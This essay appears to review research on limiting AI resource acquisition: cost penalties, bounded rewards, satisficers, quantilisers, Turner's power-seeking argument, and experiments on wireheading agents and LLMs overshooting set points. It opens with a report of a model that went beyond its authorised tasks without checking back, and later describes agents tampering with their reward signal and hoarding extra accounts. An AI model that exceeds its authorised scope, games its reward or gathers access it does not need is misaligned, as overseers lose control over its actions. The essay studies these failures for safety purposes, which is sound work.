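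A recent case suggests that companies have not solved this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in the tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said that balancing such persistence against staying within scope remains difficult.

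### An experiment that would separate the views

The evidence supports the cost view on the point that is easiest to test, which is that a model trained with a cost on a resource can learn to use less of it. The model often loses little accuracy, and it cuts back most where more of the resource would help least. The artificial foragers learned to use time in a similar way. None of these experiments tests whether the restraint extends to resources that had no cost in training.

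Researchers could begin such a test by training three groups of copies of one model on a wide mix of tasks. Every copy could search for information and collect things that last from one task to the next, such as credits or access to extra accounts, which would be easy to take but only occasionally useful. One group would train without penalties, one with a penalty for searches, and one with penalties for both searches and unnecessary collecting.

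They would then freeze the models and give them unfamiliar tasks, without mentioning any penalty. If penalizing the use of one resource teaches general restraint, the second group should collect less than the first. If it only teaches the models to search less, the two groups should collect about the same amount, or the second might collect more wherever an extra account saved it a search. The third group would show whether a direct penalty on collecting carries over to kinds of access not in its training. If the first group collected almost nothing that its tasks didn't need, the no-drive view would be right about these models, and a penalty would have little to restrain.

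Finally, the researchers would resume training without penalties and record how many steps it took for each habit to disappear. They would need to repeat this with tasks in which collecting more raises the reward and tasks in which it doesn't, since only the first kind is a demanding test of the model's restraint.

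## Does a bounded reward produce a bounded agent?

A cost penalty is least able to limit acquisition when collecting more always raises the reward. Bounding the reward is meant to prevent that, but an agent that pursues a bounded reward well might still find a use for extra resources, and training might not produce an agent that pursues it well.

### Insurance against a small risk

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for holding 100 units at the end of a task, and nothing extra for holding more. Its plan works 99% of the time. Gathering spare units first would raise this to 99.9%, because the agent could use them if something went wrong. The expected reward would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, so an agent that maximises expected reward gathers the spare units, even though the reward stops growing at 100. Animals carry fat for a similar reason when their food supply is unreliable.

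If gathering the hoard carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent does better without it, because it would get 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989 with the hoard and 0.99 without. Such a small penalty is enough because the reward is bounded. The plan already works 99% of the time, so no hoard could add more than 0.01. If the agent instead earned 1 for every unit it held, another 100 units would add 100, and a penalty of 0.01 would not change its choice.

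Like any fixed penalty, this one has less effect if the reward is scaled up. With a reward of 10 for success, the hoard adds 0.09 to the expected reward, which is more than the penalty, so the agent takes it. The agent also takes the hoard if it raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%, though in that case the engineers might want it to.

A set point that penalises a surplus as well as a shortage can discourage hoarding without a cost penalty, but only if the hoard counts towards the level that the engineers measure. An agent with a set point for one resource could still guard against a shortage by hoarding something else, such as money or access to extra accounts.

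### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Engineers could instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches some threshold rather than seeking the highest. With a threshold of 0.95, the plain plan and the hoarding plan are both acceptable, and the satisficer has no preference between them. If there is one plain plan and nine that build up a hoard first, a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable plans hoards 90% of the time.

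Turner, whose counting theorem about shutdown Thorstad criticises, has developed this into a general argument that satisficers also tend to seek power. In the earlier example, shutting down left an agent in one state, while entering a room gave it a choice of two. Rewards of 10, 6 and 2 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Suppose a satisficer chooses at random among the states worth at least 5. It shuts down half the time in the four assignments where shutdown is worth 10 or 6, and never in the other two. Averaged over all six, it shuts down a third of the time, as often as a maximiser would. With a threshold of 0, it would choose among all three states and still shut down a third of the time.

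Turner's proof relies on two properties of the satisficer. The satisficer responds only to the expected reward of each outcome, so two outcomes that swap rewards also swap their chances of being chosen. Adding outcomes to a set also never makes the satisficer less likely to choose from that set. Many other agents have these properties, including one that minimises its reward and one that aims for an exact amount. The result therefore depends on how readily a new goal changes the agent's choices, and hardly at all on how much reward the agent seeks.

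The argument assumes that gaining power opens up more outcomes, and that the agent can choose an outcome and bring it about. An agent that acts at random mostly can't do this. In Pac-Man, random moves usually get the player eaten early, whereas reaching a randomly chosen final state usually requires surviving the first level. For this reason, Turner did not expect the reinforcement learning of the time to produce policies that reliably seek power in the real world.

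The argument also relies on counting every way of shuffling the rewards, so it is open to Thorstad's objection that training doesn't assign values at random. An engineer who rewards an agent for holding 100 units has chosen one assignment deliberately, and we can infer little about that assignment from the count. Turner accepts that engineers could avoid the result by knowing enough about the goal in advance, but considers this risky because people often can't foresee what a stated goal will lead to. The argument is therefore weak evidence that a satisficer with a well-chosen target would hoard, but better evidence that lowering the threshold would not stop a satisficer that was inclined to hoard.

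### Quantilisers and aspirations

A quantiliser limits hoarding by starting from a base distribution over plans, such as the probability that a careful person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction of the distribution, such as the best tenth. If a careful person would take the hoard once in 1,000 tries, hoarding plans make up at most 1% of the best tenth, even if they all rank at the top, so the quantiliser hoards at most 1% of the time. Picking from the best fraction $q$ makes any kind of plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

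This protection comes entirely from the base distribution. If that distribution assigns every possible plan the same probability, and nine plans in ten involve hoarding, the quantiliser will usually hoard. Turner's result covers quantilisers of this kind. A base distribution modelled on people avoids that problem, but the agent may then copy human excess, such as the overearning of Hsee's participants.

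The research project SatisfIA points out that ranking complete policies is difficult in practice because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. With four actions in each of 50 states, there are about $10^{30}$ policies. An agent could instead draw ten policies from the base distribution and take the best. That would preserve the limit, because ten draws are at most ten times as likely as one to include a hoarding policy.

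SatisfIA studies aspiration-based agents, whose goal is to make the expected amount of something equal to a stated value. A satisficer that wants at least 100 paperclips might still make as many as possible, but doing so would usually miss a target of exactly 100. An agent with an accurate model of the world can hit any target between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. The crudest method is to toss a weighted coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise the total. In SatisfIA's example, an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect because the average temperature would be right.

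The project's algorithm avoids such extremes by setting a new target at every step. In one example, an agent wants apples from a market. It can walk, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time with a probability of 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected number of apples can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 if it walks, and from 2 to 4 if it takes public transport.

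Suppose the target is 3 apples and the agent takes public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of arriving in time. The target is halfway between 2 and 4, the lowest and highest expected totals for this choice. If the agent arrives in time, its new target is therefore 4.5, halfway between the 3 apples in one pack and the 6 in two. It meets this by tossing a fair coin to decide between one pack and two. The expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, which matches the original target. The agent could also have met that target by walking and buying one pack, with no risk of coming home empty-handed. Many policies usually meet the same target, and SatisfIA proposes using this freedom to choose the safer ones, such as those that change the world less.

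That second choice matters in the hoard example. The plain plan meets a target of exactly 0.99, but so does an agent that takes the hoard 99.1% of the time and otherwise does nothing, since 0.991 × 0.999 is about 0.99. Only the preference for less impact, which is in effect a cost penalty, rules out the hoard.

SatisfIA's guarantee also requires engineers to write the decision algorithm and keep it separate from whatever the agent learns. The project excludes systems in which one trained network makes all the decisions. Its results therefore don't apply directly to language models, where training produces both the knowledge and the decision-making.

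### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer tested whether a standard training algorithm, PPO, can learn its task when part of the reward is bounded. The tests used two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the second, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earned a reward of up to 1 for solving the task, with higher rewards for faster solutions.

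Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and rose slowly towards 1 until the agent relieved it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent earned a homeostatic reward for reducing it. For some agents, one of the seven available actions reset all three needs to zero. Taking that action is a form of wireheading, which means getting reward by tampering with the signal that measures success.

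In the first world, Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether the algorithm normalised its learning signal, that is, rescaled it within each batch of experience. The table shows how many training runs ended with an agent that reliably solved the task.

| World | Steps for a need to rise from 0 to 1 | Learning signal normalised | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
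| First | 160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| First | 160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| First | 40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| First | 40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Second | 160 | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the reset action, agents in the first world solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only 14–17% of them. Meanwhile, their needs stayed low, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from relief.

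This behaviour was a failure of the learning algorithm, since the reward favoured solving the task. The total reward from relief can't exceed the starting drive, so an agent that fails the task gets at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated the reward an agent could get by solving the task in 200 layouts of each world. The best solutions, with one or two resets, always gave at least 1.46, about twice the maximum for failing. An ideal agent would therefore use the reset once or twice and still solve the task.

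Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random, so it chooses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. That keeps its needs low and earns most of the available relief before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards for resetting may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The trained agents' behaviour fits this explanation. They still acted almost at random, and when their needs grew slowly, they used the reset less often than chance. They are therefore more accurately described as never having learned the task than as having learned to prefer tampering.

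### What a small charge changed

Metoyer then charged agents in the first world for each reset, with slowly growing needs and a normalised learning signal.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

It may seem surprising that a cost of 0.1 was enough, since the first reset in an attempt earns 0.75. But the needs return slowly. If nothing else relieves them, a reset $k$ steps after the previous one earns

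$$3\left(\frac{k}{160}\right)^2.$$

This exceeds 0.01 after about 9 steps but doesn't exceed 0.1 until about 29 steps. The higher cost therefore discouraged frequent resetting while leaving the first reset worthwhile. This result contradicted Metoyer's prediction that agents would keep resetting and failing at this cost.

In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent would stop resetting once the cost passed 0.0114, because a reset barely helps an agent that is about to relieve its needs by solving the task anyway. Metoyer tested no costs between 0.01 and 0.1, so it isn't clear whether a real learner needs a higher cost than an ideal agent to stop resetting.

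Agents could also get stuck without the reset. When needs grew faster, some agents in the first world kept picking up and dropping the key because each pick-up relieved a need. No run ended this way when a need took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, but 18 of 20 did when it took 30. These agents lost reward overall because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. In the second world, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them later stopped doing so.

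These are small experiments by one researcher, with one learning algorithm and mostly one set of settings. The reset was always within reach, which it might not be in a real system. The ideal-agent calculations assume an agent that can see the whole world, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. Nine of Metoyer's 23 preregistered hypotheses were unsupported, including the prediction that key-collecting would persist in the second world. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. Still, the gap between 2 of 80 and 71 of 80 is far too large to be chance, and it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a bounded reward is safe because exploiting it can't earn much.

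### Learning when to stop eating

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested set points more directly, using benchmarks that Pihlakas began with Pyykkö. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid containing food. In one version, more food is always better. In another, the agent still earns points for food but loses points if its internal level gets too low or too high. A third version adds a separate need for drink.

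Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, for about a million steps each, using three network designs for each algorithm. The table gives average scores in layouts the agents had not seen, with the range across the three designs. It also includes hand-written rules and the language model GPT-4o-mini, which had one trial per test.

| Agent | More food is always better | Set point for food | Set points for food and drink |
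|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 | −184.37 to −182.10 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 | −184.61 to −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.50 to 0.62 | −92.33 to −92.29 | −184.56 to −184.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini gathered food about as well as the handwritten rules when more was always better, but did no better than random actions once there was a set point. At least some agents probably ate nothing, which is a failure to learn rather than acquisitiveness. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two, and several A2C agents had the same two averages when the layout was fixed. An agent that never ate would get the same score every time, whereas the score of an agent that overate would depend on how soon it reached the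 food.

Other agents have learned to regulate themselves. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) kept exploring and found what it needed to stay near its set point. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) studies agents with several needs. An agent that stays beside one plentiful resource lets its levels of the others run down, and giving each need its own learning module helps. Training can therefore produce an agent that keeps to a set point, but this appears harder to learn than pursuing a reward for always having more.

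### Language models that lost track of enough

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on a task with no map to explore. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume, while random events raised or lowered an internal level. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of the gap. The models received the rules and then a running record of their own choices and scores, but they were not trained on the points. Each model did every test ten times.

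Both models usually kept a single level close to its target. With two independent levels, they often controlled both at first and then let one keep rising. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one that was already too high and finished 227 units above the target. In the worst published run, it finished 10,978 units above the target, and on the last step it earned 6 points for consumption and lost 109,780 for the excess.

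The worst run looks more like a habit than the unlimited maximising that Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to. The model consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and near the end 310, 315, 320 and 325. The test had no upper limit, so an agent that maximised without limit could have taken thousands of units at once. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy the pattern in their record of past choices, but they also consider a learned bias towards maximising, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

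The models also struggled with benefits that grow ever more slowly, the scheme suggested earlier for money and computing power. They could divide up to 10 units per step between two goods, each with a logarithmic benefit. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put every unit into the first good for the last 90 steps and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. By the test's formula, its benefit was about 254 points. An even final split would have given about 337 and avoided a penalty for imbalance. Telling the models to balance the goods helped but did not prevent every failure.

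It is hard to tell how common these failures are, because the published tables show selected runs and Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that the failures begin at different steps and affect different levels, so averages would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but counting the failed runs would have avoided this problem.

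Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. No replication on newer models appears to have been published, and Three Laws, the research group behind the tests, reports none in its listed posts up to July 2026. The nearest independent evidence that Pihlakas and colleagues cite is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that failed badly. As in the set-point tests, the failures were not clearly linked to the model's context window filling up. But Vending-Bench measures whether a model can run a business for a long time, not whether it stops when it has enough.

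The language-model results are therefore fairly good evidence that describing a set point to a model doesn't ensure the model will keep to it. They are much weaker evidence about a model trained with a bounded reward, which is the approach proposed under the satiation view.

### Bounds and costs together

The hoard example suggests that set points and cost penalties work better together than alone, although on the satiation view set points are an alternative to penalties. Bounding the reward leaves only a small gain from hoarding, so a small penalty is enough to outweigh it.

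Metoyer's results support part of this conclusion. In the first world, with a normalised learning signal, agents rewarded only for the task solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs and a reset with no penalty reduced this to 1 of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 per reset raised it to 20 of 20. The improvement over the task reward alone probably came from the one-off rewards for finding the key and opening the door, because agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as those whose needs did. The experiment does show that a penalty can make a satiation signal useful when an agent could otherwise exploit it.

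Engineers could bound the reward for completing a task and penalize the resources the system uses. Suppose a system earns 1 for finding ten suitable hotels, earns nothing for an eleventh, and loses a fixed amount for each search. If finding ten usually takes 20 searches, the penalty per search has to stay below 0.05, or the system would do better not to try. A penalty of 0.01 leaves a net reward of 0.8 after 20 searches, and any search after the list is complete lowers the reward. The bound helps engineers choose the penalty because it tells them the most the task can be worth.

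Designers still have to identify what to penalize. Metoyer could penalize tampering because there was only one way to do it and the program recorded every use. A system that can write its own programs might find ways to influence its score that nobody has listed, and neither the bound nor the penalty on searches would penalize those.
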